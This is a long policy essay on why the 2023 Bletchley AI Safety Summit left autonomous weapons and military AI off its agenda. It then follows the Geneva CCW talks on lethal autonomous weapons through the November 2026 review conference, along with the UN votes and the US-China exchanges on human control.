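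Diplomats also had other places to discuss weapons. By November 2023 the Geneva talks were almost ten years old, the first REAIM summit had taken place, and a resolution was before the First Committee. Britain had already been criticised for adding another meeting to a crowded field, according to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023). The UK government wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative". Negotiating on weapons at Bletchley might even have harmed the Geneva talks, because governments that disliked those talks could have cited the summit as a reason to wait.

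The organisers were in a hurry, as Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, explained in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and neither he nor the developers could predict what those models would be able to do. When he gave this evidence, he had been in the department for only ten weeks.

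The meeting had only about 100 participants and lasted two days, so many subjects had to be left out. When an MP complained that the organisers had left out the creative industries, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, replied that a two-day conversation about frontier AI could not include everybody (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023)). Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, gives two general reasons why rich countries favour small meetings: similar governments agree faster, and for now only a few countries need to act together to reduce most of the risk. She thinks, however, that rich countries undervalue wider meetings.

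The narrow agenda produced results quickly. The governments agreed on what frontier AI was, which Clifford said had been contentious, and commissioned the scientific report under Yoshua Bengio. Nine companies agreed to let a smaller group of governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. The same officials probably could not have done all this in ten weeks if they had also had to settle what human control of a weapon means. Earl Attlee, a Conservative peer, later told the House of Lords that with both sides jamming drones in Ukraine, a treaty on such weapons would be hard to negotiate even if it were a very high priority (Parallel Parliament (2024)).

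The most common explanation for leaving weapons out is China's attendance. In August 2023 Darren Jones, then an opposition Labour MP, predicted in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023) that if China came, "the military aspect will be off the agenda". He thought tension between China and the United States and the importance of arms manufacturing to the British economy would make the subject too difficult. If China stayed away, he expected some discussion but no conclusion.

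Michael Frank makes a similar point in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. He noticed that when participants discussed cyber attacks, they seemed to consider only those by non-state actors, although many specialists in Washington worried mainly about China. The hosts had invited China in order to set aside its rivalry with the United States, so they could hardly start an argument about it. Biological weapons were an easier subject because, Frank writes, every country present had joined the treaty that bans them, though in fact Israel had not. Governments had no comparable agreement on autonomous weapons.

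The choice of participants also suited a discussion of models. Researchers from the British government's AI taskforce opened the roundtables by demonstrating what current systems could do. The executives who attended decided when their companies released models and who could test them, so they could make useful promises about both, but they could promise much less about how an army would choose its targets.

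### The critics' account

Critics of the omission start with who set the agenda. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence with Clifford, told MPs that Britain had "set a lot of the tram lines by hosting the first one". Britain was also planning to use AI throughout its armed forces, "from 'back office' to battlespace", according to the 2022 defence strategy that Baroness Hodgson quoted in the Lords debate. The United States, China, France, Israel and India, which were also developing military AI, attended the Bletchley summit. A country with a small army or none, such as Sierra Leone or Costa Rica, may well consider a foreign power's drones a more pressing danger than a model that escapes its developers' control.

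The word "misuse" is central to the critics' case. Clifford told MPs that the misuse sessions had looked at how powerful systems might aid "bad actors who wish to do us harm". A government using that definition is unlikely to count its own forces, or its allies', among the dangers.

In the House of Commons on 9 November 2023, the Labour MP Stephen Doughty asked whether ministers were urgently assessing how hostile states were "weaponising AI for military and other purposes". Donelan answered that misuse was one of the three pillars of risk discussed at the summit, and that AI could amplify existing dangers such as biochemical warfare. She was therefore willing to discuss hostile states' weapons under the heading of misuse. Neither raised the use of AI by British or allied forces.

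The UK Government made the same distinction in February 2024, in its reply to the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. Ministers wrote that "some adversaries may seek to misuse advanced AI technologies", while Britain would use AI safely and responsibly. They may well have been sincere, and even right about their own forces, but every government at Bletchley could have said the same of itself. If each government calls itself responsible and none wants to quarrel with the others, they can discuss only terrorists and criminals as misusers.

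After the Seoul summit of May 2024, Bree Megivern of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, called military AI "the elephant in the room". She argues that governments' wider AI safety efforts will be ineffective unless they also regulate military AI. Her example is Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters. Baroness Hodgson told the Lords that officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target.

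Lavender supports the critics' case because, like the Israeli army's Gospel software, it only proposes targets, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover it. The reply that diplomats were already dealing with weapons in Geneva is therefore incomplete. In November 2023, the main international initiatives that covered such targeting software were REAIM and the American declaration on military AI, both voluntary.

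Drone Wars UK, a British member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, criticises Britain's choice of forum. It reports that the Lords committee found it "surprising" that ministers wanted to confine talks on autonomous weapons to the CCW's expert group, where a year of discussion had "led to no substantive results". A sceptic might conclude that Britain preferred this group because it was unlikely to reach agreement. The same argument could be made about leaving weapons off the Bletchley agenda, though Drone Wars UK does not make it.

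Other critics focus on the companies. Frank reports that many civil-society groups saw the narrow agenda as a takeover of AI safety by powerful corporate interests. Most of those in London that week met at the British Library because they were not on the guest list. Their main concerns were discrimination and work, but their argument also applies to weapons, because a company with defence customers has a commercial reason to prefer discussing terrorists. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* argues that military AI firms such as Palantir have significant influence over British defence programmes.

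The government's list of attendees at Bletchley included Palantir and Helsing, a German company founded to supply AI to armed forces. Most of the companies there worked on general-purpose models or the chips and services behind them, but the organisers could have consulted these two if they had wanted to discuss AI on the battlefield.

Officials who list the ways other people might harm their country, and consult the companies they already know, will probably arrive at something like the Bletchley agenda, so the critics' account could be true without any secret decision to protect anyone's weapons. This makes the account plausible but hard to test, because officials would have left no record of a decision they never consciously made.

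### What the organisers knew and what they gave as reasons

The organisers left out autonomous weapons even though the subject had come up in consultations before the summit. The government and its partners had arranged 24 events for businesses, academics and civil society. In its summary of them, the UK government records that attendees worried about violence resulting from AI misuse, including "direct threats to life, such as deployment of autonomous weapons systems". Officials cautioned that any view in the summary might come from a single participant, so it does not show how common the worry was, only that at least one participant used "misuse" in a broader sense than the organisers did.

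The British government stated a preference about forums only after the Bletchley summit. The chair's summary mentioned REAIM, and in February 2024 ministers called the CCW expert group the most appropriate place to advance negotiations on autonomous weapons. They probably thought the same when they were planning the summit, but their paper on its scope named neither forum.

In 2024 South Korea hosted both a frontier AI summit and a REAIM summit, and kept military AI for REAIM. This gives some support to the division-of-labour argument. Whatever South Korea's reasons, it was plainly not trying to avoid military AI altogether.

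In September 2025, 42 states backed negotiating on the expert group's draft, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, but not Britain (Moyes, 2025, *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*). Moyes, who works for the campaign group Article 36, points out that Britain had repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum. If Britain left weapons out of its summit because the CCW was dealing with them, one would expect it to help the CCW finish that work, though it may have had honest doubts about the draft.

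The organisers said they had adapted the summit to accommodate China. Clifford told MPs they had to keep the declaration "relatively high-level" and that it was important to find some common ground. Jones and Frank suggest that the organisers dropped military AI for this reason, but Clifford did not say so. Neither Jones nor Frank was an organiser, and Jones was writing before the agenda existed.

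There are two reasons to doubt that China's presence is the whole explanation. First, China and the United States had both endorsed the REAIM call to action in February 2023, so they could agree to a text on military AI if it was mild enough. Second, the British hosts had planned part of the summit without China. On the second day, the prime minister discussed security co-operation and the testing of models with like-minded governments and AI companies, while ministers from all 28 countries, including China, met separately. The hosts could have raised their own side's military use of AI in the smaller session without having to negotiate with Beijing. They may have had an innocent reason not to, since they had planned that session around access to companies' models. Still, China's presence explains why the declaration left out military AI better than it explains why the whole summit did.

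There is no direct evidence that companies asked the organisers to keep weapons off the agenda. The government did depend on the companies' co-operation, because no law required them to hand over their models for testing. That gave the companies some influence over what the summit could achieve, but it doesn't show that they influenced how the summit treated weapons.

### What the Southern governments did at Bletchley

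Bletchley was more inclusive than most earlier meetings on AI. Frank lists nine participating countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, that belonged to none of the main existing groups (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI). Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria endorsed the declaration, according to *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration* by ADS, the trade association of Britain's aerospace and defence companies.

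The published summaries do not show that Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria or any other Southern government asked to discuss weapons. Somebody mentioned military use, since the chair noted it as a further risk without naming the speaker. When MPs asked Clifford where agreement had been hardest, he named open-source models, the breadth of the term "safety" and the place of the global South. By the last he meant the division between a few "AI makers" in the United States, London and China and the many "AI takers" elsewhere. He did not list weapons, but he had declined to describe individual contributions in closed sessions, so his answer is only weak evidence that nobody pressed the issue.

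Several of the same governments were active on autonomous weapons elsewhere. Brazil and Chile had joined the Belén Communiqué in February 2023, and Nigeria and the Philippines had sponsored Draft Protocol VI. SIPRI cites a Philippine call for "Indo-Pacific voices to address lethal autonomous weapons systems risk" six weeks after Bletchley. Perhaps these governments were content to discuss models in England and weapons in New York or Geneva. That would support the organisers, because states on both sides of the treaty dispute would have accepted the division. But they may have concluded that they could not change the subject of a two-day meeting where each was a guest with one seat.

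Adan had warned of this second possibility before the summit. Early agreements, she wrote, can lock in ways of framing a problem that later make wider support harder to win, particularly if they emphasise the spread of dangerous technology in a way that seems to conflict with economic development. She was not writing about autonomous weapons, but the scope Britain chose in 2023 has lasted, and the 2025 footnote in Paris cited earlier summits' approach as its justification.

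Austria, which led the resolution in New York, did not take part, and neither did Costa Rica, Sierra Leone or any Caribbean state. These were some of the treaty's most determined supporters, and their absence made it less likely that anyone would insist on discussing weapons. The hosts did invite the Philippines and Nigeria, which also support the treaty, so it would be unfair to infer that they had kept supporters out.

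### What changed when India was host

India's seven themes for the Delhi summit of February 2026 also left out the armed forces. This is some evidence against the view that rich Western hosts had been keeping weapons off the agenda against the wishes of the Global South.

Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, describe the Delhi meeting as a continuation of Paris, moving away from safety and governance towards innovation and national AI champions. They complain that industry set much of the tone and that civil-society groups had no place in the main discussions. They do not mention weapons in their criticism, so military use was not necessarily the most obvious omission even to people who wanted a fairer summit.

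The Delhi summit weakens the argument about lack of time and space. India recorded 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley, and for the first time attendance was not by invitation only. A summit of that size could have made room for a session on military AI. By 2026, the subject was presumably left out because India did not want a session on it, or because nobody expected one.

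India is a poor proxy for the states that want a treaty, because it has large armed forces and voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Its summit counts against the theory that the omission was just a Western preference, but it fits the theory that countries with military ambitions keep their weapons off the agenda of general AI meetings. A summit in Brazil, the Philippines or Sierra Leone would better test whether a host that wants a treaty would include weapons. The next summit is due in 2027 in Geneva, where the weapons talks are also held.

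### The habit of leaving defence out

The EU, the Council of Europe and the UN General Assembly also left military uses out of their general texts on AI. China is not a member of either European organisation, so its presence cannot explain why those two did so. European lawmakers were following older rules that leave national defence largely to member states. British officials had no such rule at Bletchley, and because the declaration was not binding, it could have mentioned military uses without legal difficulty.

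Habit may still have mattered more than law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for the summit, while the Ministry of Defence had its own AI strategy and ethical principles. Officials tend to stay out of another ministry's subject, and they rarely write down why. This is also an inference, but it would explain why the scope paper gave no reason for leaving out military uses, though it gave one for leaving out job losses, which civil servants in a technology department would expect people to ask about.

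Critics can accept all of this and still object that a habit of protecting armed forces from outside scrutiny suits governments with powerful militaries, and that those governments helped to form it. British ministers acknowledged in February 2024 that they refused to define autonomous weapons partly because a definition might lead to a ban. This shows they had a motive to keep the subject away from a summit they wanted to succeed, but not that the motive shaped the agenda four months earlier. On the available evidence, haste, a narrow brief and departmental habit are enough to explain the omission at Bletchley, and China's presence was a further reason for caution about the text.

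### Would weapons have sunk the summit?

Defenders of the omission can point out that all 28 governments at Bletchley endorsed the declaration, whereas the REAIM summits, which cover military AI, have never produced a document that every government present endorsed. The share of governments endorsing fell from 71 per cent at the first REAIM summit to 41 per cent on the day of the third. Including military AI therefore seems to make governments less willing to endorse.

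| Text | Subject | Support | United States | China | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, February 2023 | Military AI | 57 of 80 governments | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Frontier AI | All 28 governments, and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First Committee resolution, November 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | Yes | Abstained | No | Yes |
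| Paris civil statement, February 2025 | Civil AI | 62 states, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The vote in New York is the most useful comparison because it took place on the same day as the Bletchley Declaration. Six of the 28 governments at Bletchley, including China and India, did not support the resolution. If the hosts had put the resolution's wording into their declaration, they might have lost about a fifth of the signatures. Which governments they lost would have mattered more than how many. Donelan told MPs that no serious conversation about AI was possible without the leading AI nations, and China's signature was one of the achievements she was proudest of.

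But the hosts could have used milder wording, such as a sentence recognising that military AI carries risks and welcoming work on the issue elsewhere. Governments would have been agreeing to far less than in the UN resolution, which began a formal process of collecting states' views. The chair's summary contains something close to such a sentence, though no other government had to sign it. China had accepted a general text on military AI in The Hague. India and Brazil had not endorsed that text, perhaps for opposite reasons, since Brazil wants a binding treaty and India has resisted one. A mild sentence would probably have made the negotiation longer and perhaps lost the hosts a signature or two.

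In 2025 France put weapons in a separate declaration. Far fewer states signed it than signed the civil statement, but nothing suggests that the declaration damaged the civil statement. Britain's stated objections to the civil statement did not concern the weapons text. Britain could have tried the same in 2023. A side declaration would have been a weak result for supporters of a treaty, but it would have put military use on the programme without asking China to endorse anything.

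The fall in support for REAIM is weak evidence about Bletchley for three reasons. The British hosts chose their 28 guests and could negotiate with each of them, whereas REAIM had to satisfy 80 or more governments. The third REAIM text also asked for more than the first, so the governments that refused it were refusing more. After its change of administration in 2025, the United States declined the civil text in Paris as well as the military one in A Coruña, so military AI can't be the only cause.

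Who sponsors a text also matters. Lord Stevens pointed out in the Lords in April 2024 that China and Russia had not endorsed the American political declaration on military AI, although China had accepted the first REAIM text. Beijing might have seen a British text on military AI as more like the American one than the REAIM one. These cases don't show how China would have reacted at Bletchley, and there is no public record that the hosts asked.

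### The Lords committee and the Bletchley principles

Britain persuaded 27 other countries to endorse the Bletchley declaration. One month later, the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems called the declaration "inevitably, aspirational", but commended its contents and encouraged the government to "apply its principles to AI in defence".

In February 2024 ministers replied that the Bletchley principles were "well aligned" with the Ministry of Defence's existing approach, and that both stressed AI that was human-centric, trustworthy, safe and responsible. They said they would examine options for applying the principles "more explicitly" when they next updated their policy. The ministry would also work with the new AI Safety Institute to understand potential threats from frontier AI.

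This answer was friendlier than the one the committee received on defining autonomous weapons. Ministers also conceded something to the critics by not saying that principles written for civilian AI were unsuitable for an army. If the principles already matched defence policy, the government would have risked little by saying so in the declaration.

However, the match was mostly in wording. Almost any defence ministry would call its AI safe and responsible, and the reply did not explain how anyone outside the ministry could check. The government had been more demanding of companies. Mian told MPs that Britain needed a public institute to test models because companies should not be "marking their own homework". The Ministry of Defence did have an ethics panel with outside members, but one of the ministry's most senior officials chaired it, and by February 2024 the ministry had not published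 the minutes of the panel's six meetings. Applying the lesson of Bletchley to defence would have meant giving independent experts, with security clearance where necessary, the power to test military systems and report on them to Parliament. Ministers promised only to examine options for the panel's future, including whether independent experts could consider sensitive cases.

In April 2024 Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, told the Lords that the summit had been a welcome initiative "but it did not cover defence", and urged the government to press for an international agreement on autonomous weapons. Baroness Hodgson, another committee member, said she hoped weapons would be "part of the conversation at future summits".

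Although the Bletchley summit had left out autonomous weapons, the UK Government cited it in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General on the subject. The government presented the summit, its AI Safety Institute and its national AI strategy as evidence that Britain was "leading efforts in the regulation of AI".

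## Whether the weapons talks have filled the gap

Defenders of the Bletchley agenda could point out that diplomats were already discussing weapons elsewhere. By December 2026 those forums had produced an agreed description of autonomous weapons, a non-binding text on human judgement, and a series of resolutions in New York, each supported by more than 150 states, but no binding rule. The CCW's parties have given themselves until 2028 to write an "instrument", but have not decided whether it will be a treaty.

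The frontier summits have not created legal duties either, so the lack of a treaty does not by itself show that the weapons talks failed. Unlike at the summits, most of the governments in Geneva have asked to negotiate binding rules, but a few have been able to block those negotiations.

### From guiding principles to "elements of an instrument"

The CCW's parties held three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up the expert group. The group's first notable result was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties adopted in 2019. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for them because nobody can hold a machine accountable. States should review new weapons and consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists acquiring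 them, but the list contains no ban.

At an earlier session of the group, Russia and the United States objected even to naming human control among the critical issues, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings, favours a treaty, but the later record shows the same resistance to the phrase "human control".

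At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, treaty supporters pressed for negotiations but did not get them. The parties instead told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The group could use existing CCW protocols as an example, which supporters could read as a hint of a treaty, though opponents could ignore it. The parties gave the group ten days of meetings for 2022. Stop Killer Robots called the result "shockingly" short of what the world needed.

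The 2023 mandate was more specific. It called for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so Brazil could work on them as the outline of a treaty while the United States worked on the same sentences as guidance. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* argued that the mandate's wording was designed "to give an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". That was a little harsh, because the group did write the elements, but the report's prediction that they would not lead to treaty negotiations has so far been correct.

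### The draft text of 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegations commented on it. The group spent ten formal days a year on its mandate for three years, with many informal consultations in between. In den Bosch later said that the draft had moved delegates from political positions to legal, military and technical detail. Their arguments over words such as "identify" and "lethal" support his account.

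However, no state had to adopt the final version of the draft, as Stop Killer Robots pointed out. The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Negotiators often work this way because it lets them trade one clause for another. Under the consensus rule, it also meant a government could provisionally accept a sentence in 2025 and have it removed in the last week of 2026.

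Support for using the draft still grew. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) called the statement by 42 states a highlight of the September 2025 session. By August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the text, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the convention's 128 members. The parties' annual meeting did little to use this support. In 2025 it lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates of later meetings.

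### What the group agreed in September 2026

The group's mandate ran out on Friday 4 September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that day that the two countries' objections might prevent an agreement. The group did adopt a report by consensus, after cuts. Delegates discussed it the following week at a committee preparing the November conference, and their remarks appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript that is not an official record. By in den Bosch's summary, the agreed elements include:

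- a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems;
- a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgement, so that armies comply with the law of armed conflict, and an explanation of how people exercise them;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects in different circumstances;
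- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The American, Brazilian and Singaporean delegates all spoke of "control and human judgment". The word order may matter, because it attaches "human" only to "judgment". Most states had accepted "human control and judgment" in 2025, and in 2023 the group had dropped "human" from a sentence about control. Italy's delegate added that people exercise this judgment and control "directly or indirectly". An officer who sends a weapon to patrol ten kilometres of road for an hour, and approves none of its strikes, could probably meet that description by choosing the road and the hour well.

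Brazil gave the clearest account of the cuts. It said the final version omitted reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier version had mentioned. In 2023 the United States and Britain had resisted making these principles law. Brazil also said the group had weakened the language on prohibitions by removing the recognition that existing law bans weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Panama regretted the lack of ethical considerations and practical guidance on applying human judgement, and Mexico wanted firmer provisions against bias. France said work remained on legal reviews of modified weapons and on limits to a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought some of the changes "at last minute".

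Delegations that had accepted the report disagreed about what was in it. France found "clear prohibitions" there, and Spain said it followed the two-tier approach, but Cuba listed that approach among the things the group had left out. The most likely explanation is that the group kept a ban on weapons or uses that humanitarian law already forbids, but removed wording that would have made the ban easier to apply. The report would then still have two tiers, but with so little in the prohibition tier that Cuba could consider the approach missing.

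The news agency AFP presented the report as a step towards treaty talks, and Diemer (2026), in *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, described it as a first success. Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), called it "significantly watered down" but thought it still allowed for progress in November. The more optimistic reading has some merit. The American delegate said an agreed description of these weapons had "long eluded us", and Britain had refused to define them for fear that a definition would lead to a treaty. Treaty supporters now have a description that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not block.

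### What the United States and Russia said they wanted

At the same committee, the American delegate argued that the experts needed more time. They had not settled how existing rules apply to these weapons, or when a state should review a weapon after modifying it. The United States suggested a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to voluntarily share how they apply the law to their own weapons. This is a reasonable work plan, but it would have put off any decision about a treaty until the experts had finished, and the technology raises new questions every year.

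Russia was blunter, repeating its earlier objections to new restrictions and saying that the group "should remain a forum for discussions". It also called discussion in any other forum counterproductive, in effect asking states to keep the subject in the one place where Russia could block a decision.

Several other governments were closer to these two than the campaigners' accounts suggest. India wanted the group to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. Singapore's delegate said many would consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but that a premature one without the states most able to build the weapons would "hardly be considered effective". South Korea and Japan stressed keeping the major powers in the process. Britain asked for a mandate that preserved consensus and did not call for negotiations.

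Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama, the Philippines and South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate. Panama added that if the parties merely renewed the old mandate, they should cut the group's meetings to at most five days, because it saw little value in repeating ten years of discussion.

### The November review conference

Four plans were in circulation before the conference. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee responsible, proposed 15 days of negotiations a year and a draft protocol by 2028. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report, describes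 the other two. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating an instrument while leaving its legal status open. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.

On Monday 16 November, Russia held up the opening in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. Russia did not want the European Union, which attends the CCW as an observer, to speak. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who says the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week. Rauf also says many delegations find the EU hypocritical for speaking up about Ukraine and saying little about Gaza.

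The bargaining took place in closed meetings, so the most detailed account is Løvold's, in the newsletter Spoiler Alert. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, as does Stop Killer Robots. Rauf and the Associated Press confirm the final wording, but Løvold is the only source for most of the intermediate steps.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
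| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
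| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

At the start, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan, and a dozen states wanted the faster timetable. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed words. On Friday nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. During the night, supporters dropped the word "protocol" to win over the United States and Russia. An intermediate version would have kept "the presumption of a protocol", but that phrase was dropped too.

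After losing the noun, supporters also lost the verb "negotiate". Løvold writes that Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and that its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If that is true, supporters could not have kept the verb by conceding more on the treaty's content. Rauf also attributes the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" to Russia. *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, does not mention Russia's objections. It attributes the difficulty to differences between states and the need for full consensus, though it quotes the campaigners' disappointment.

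The United States' role in the outcome is less clear. It opposed binding rules throughout and, by Løvold's account, helped weaken the text earlier in the week. But he names only Russia as refusing the 2:00 version, which left the instrument's legal status open. The United States might have accepted that version, or it may not have needed to object because Russia was already doing so.

### What "elaborate" allows

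The expert group will now meet in 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, it is to draft the instrument and recommend whether to adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release (reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Associated Press that it was a significant achievement, but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said the parties were "pushing the can down the road".

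The word "elaborate" leaves room for a treaty. In 2019, on Russia's own initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in December 2024 it adopted the resulting treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the expert group's mandate uses "elaborate" without mentioning one. The parties had also used "elaborate, by consensus" in the group's 2021 mandate, under which it produced no instrument.

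But the group's task has changed, from working on "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026. Each step brought it a little closer to a finished document, so the Swiss description is defensible. According to Sputnik, Thöni also said that the next stage would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states may regulate. He evidently thinks the group can still discuss bans, although its mandate no longer mentions them.

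Opponents will have at least three chances to stop a treaty, because they can object to any sentence in the group's draft, to a recommendation that it be binding, and to its adoption as a protocol. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so opponents do not need a veto to avoid new duties. Russia could have let the others write a protocol and stayed out of it, but its veto stops them from creating, under the CCW's name, a standard by which people would judge Russian weapons.

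### How the decision rules change the result

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. If all of them were CCW parties, they made up about 77 per cent of the membership. One objection was enough to stop a proposal in Geneva, but under the General Assembly's rules 98 votes would meet even the strictest requirement, a two-thirds majority, if the other 30 parties all voted against it.

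The same subject therefore produces very different results in New York.

| Vote on the autonomous-weapons resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
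| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Geneva conference, 163 states voted for the latest resolution in the First Committee. Support has hardly changed in three years, and the fluctuations probably owe more to absent delegates than to changes of policy. The important change is that the United States, which voted for the resolution in 2023, voted against it in 2025, alongside Russia.

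None of these votes created a treaty. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. Before that can happen, somebody has to call a conference where governments negotiate the text, and the Assembly has not yet called one.

Support for a treaty is also lower than the vote totals, since the United States and Britain both voted yes in 2023 while opposing new binding rules. A motion to open treaty negotiations would get fewer than 163 votes. The campaign's count of 130 states in favour of a treaty is a better guide, though some of those states have spoken only in general terms and might abstain if an ally pressed them.

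### The New York talks

At the May 2025 consultations in New York, which included states outside the CCW, in den Bosch briefed delegates on the Geneva work (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the text of his speech). The delegates broadened the discussion to include human rights and policing, but they had no mandate to agree on rules, and that decision stayed in Geneva.

The Assembly is at an even earlier stage in its work on military AI more broadly. It adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, and a second a year later, by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The second provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. This is the UN track that could deal with software that proposes targets, such as Gospel and Lavender.

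Three days is very little time for so wide a subject, and governments have no draft to argue over. The claim that another forum is dealing with military AI other than autonomous weapons is only slightly stronger than it was in 2023.

### The American and Chinese exchanges on human control

The two largest AI powers have also discussed military AI with each other. Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

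Even if both governments stand by Bessent's version, it would restrict them very little. A person is "involved" in a military decision when an officer orders a weapon's launch, so both armies could keep weapons that then choose their own targets. Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a more precise understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

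The exchanges could still help the Geneva talks, since the expert group would find it easier to agree on human control if Washington and Beijing had already agreed on wording. There is little sign of this so far, and the United States was resisting binding rules in Geneva in the same month. A bilateral understanding would also do little for Sierra Leone or Costa Rica, which took no part in the exchanges and could not hold either power to it.

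### Routes to a treaty outside the consensus rule

Supporters have not yet used Article 8 of the CCW, which Panama suggested exploring. Under it, any party may propose a new protocol, and a majority of the parties can have a conference convened to consider it. The 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the draft by August 2026 would be just enough. Opponents such as Russia could not prevent negotiations from starting by refusing a mandate. But the conference would have to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which in practice means by consensus, so Russia could still block its adoption.

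A General Assembly mandate would remove the veto. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is an encouraging example. Governments negotiated it at UN conferences that worked by consensus, and on 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. They could do this because they had a finished treaty, whereas supporters of an autonomous-weapons treaty have only a set of elements, several of which they consider too weak.

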